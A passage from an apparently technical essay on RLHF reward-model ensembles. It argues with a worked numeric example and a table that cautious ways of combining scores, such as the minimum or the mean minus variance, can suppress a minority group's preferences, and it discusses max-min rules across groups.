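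Theory predicts this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, a policy optimized against its average score performs increasingly like one optimized against the average reward model the training process produces. Averaging cancels the members' independent errors but not the errors they share. Members trained on the same pooled labels also all learn the majority's preference. On the 80/20 pair, every well-fitted member would give the majority's response about the same lead, so a penalty for disagreement among members would be close to zero. Such an ensemble can reduce a minority's proxy cost but not its disagreement cost.

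More cautious ways of combining scores could even increase the loss to a distinguishable minority from optimizing a proxy reward. Suppose few people write prompts in Portuguese, so five reward models disagree about the response those people prefer, scoring it −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. All five give the majority's usual response 0.3. Averaging the scores favors the response the Portuguese writers prefer, with a mean of 1, but taking the lowest score favors the majority's response.

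| Method of combining scores | Minority's response | Majority's response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Lowest score | −1.0 | 0.3 |

The average scores the minority's response higher, but both cautious methods score the majority's higher. They penalize responses where labels are scarce, and labels are most likely to be scarce for a minority's preferences. Coste and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they simulated disagreement among annotators by flipping 25% of the labels at random, so their data contained no consistent minority preference that the methods could have suppressed.

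Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min rule is a different safeguard, because it uses the lowest reward across groups of people instead of across random seeds. One could in principle combine the two safeguards by training reward models with several seeds for each group, averaging their rewards within each group to cancel random errors, and taking the minimum across groups to protect the worst-off. A small group's models would still share any errors caused by the group's small number of labels.
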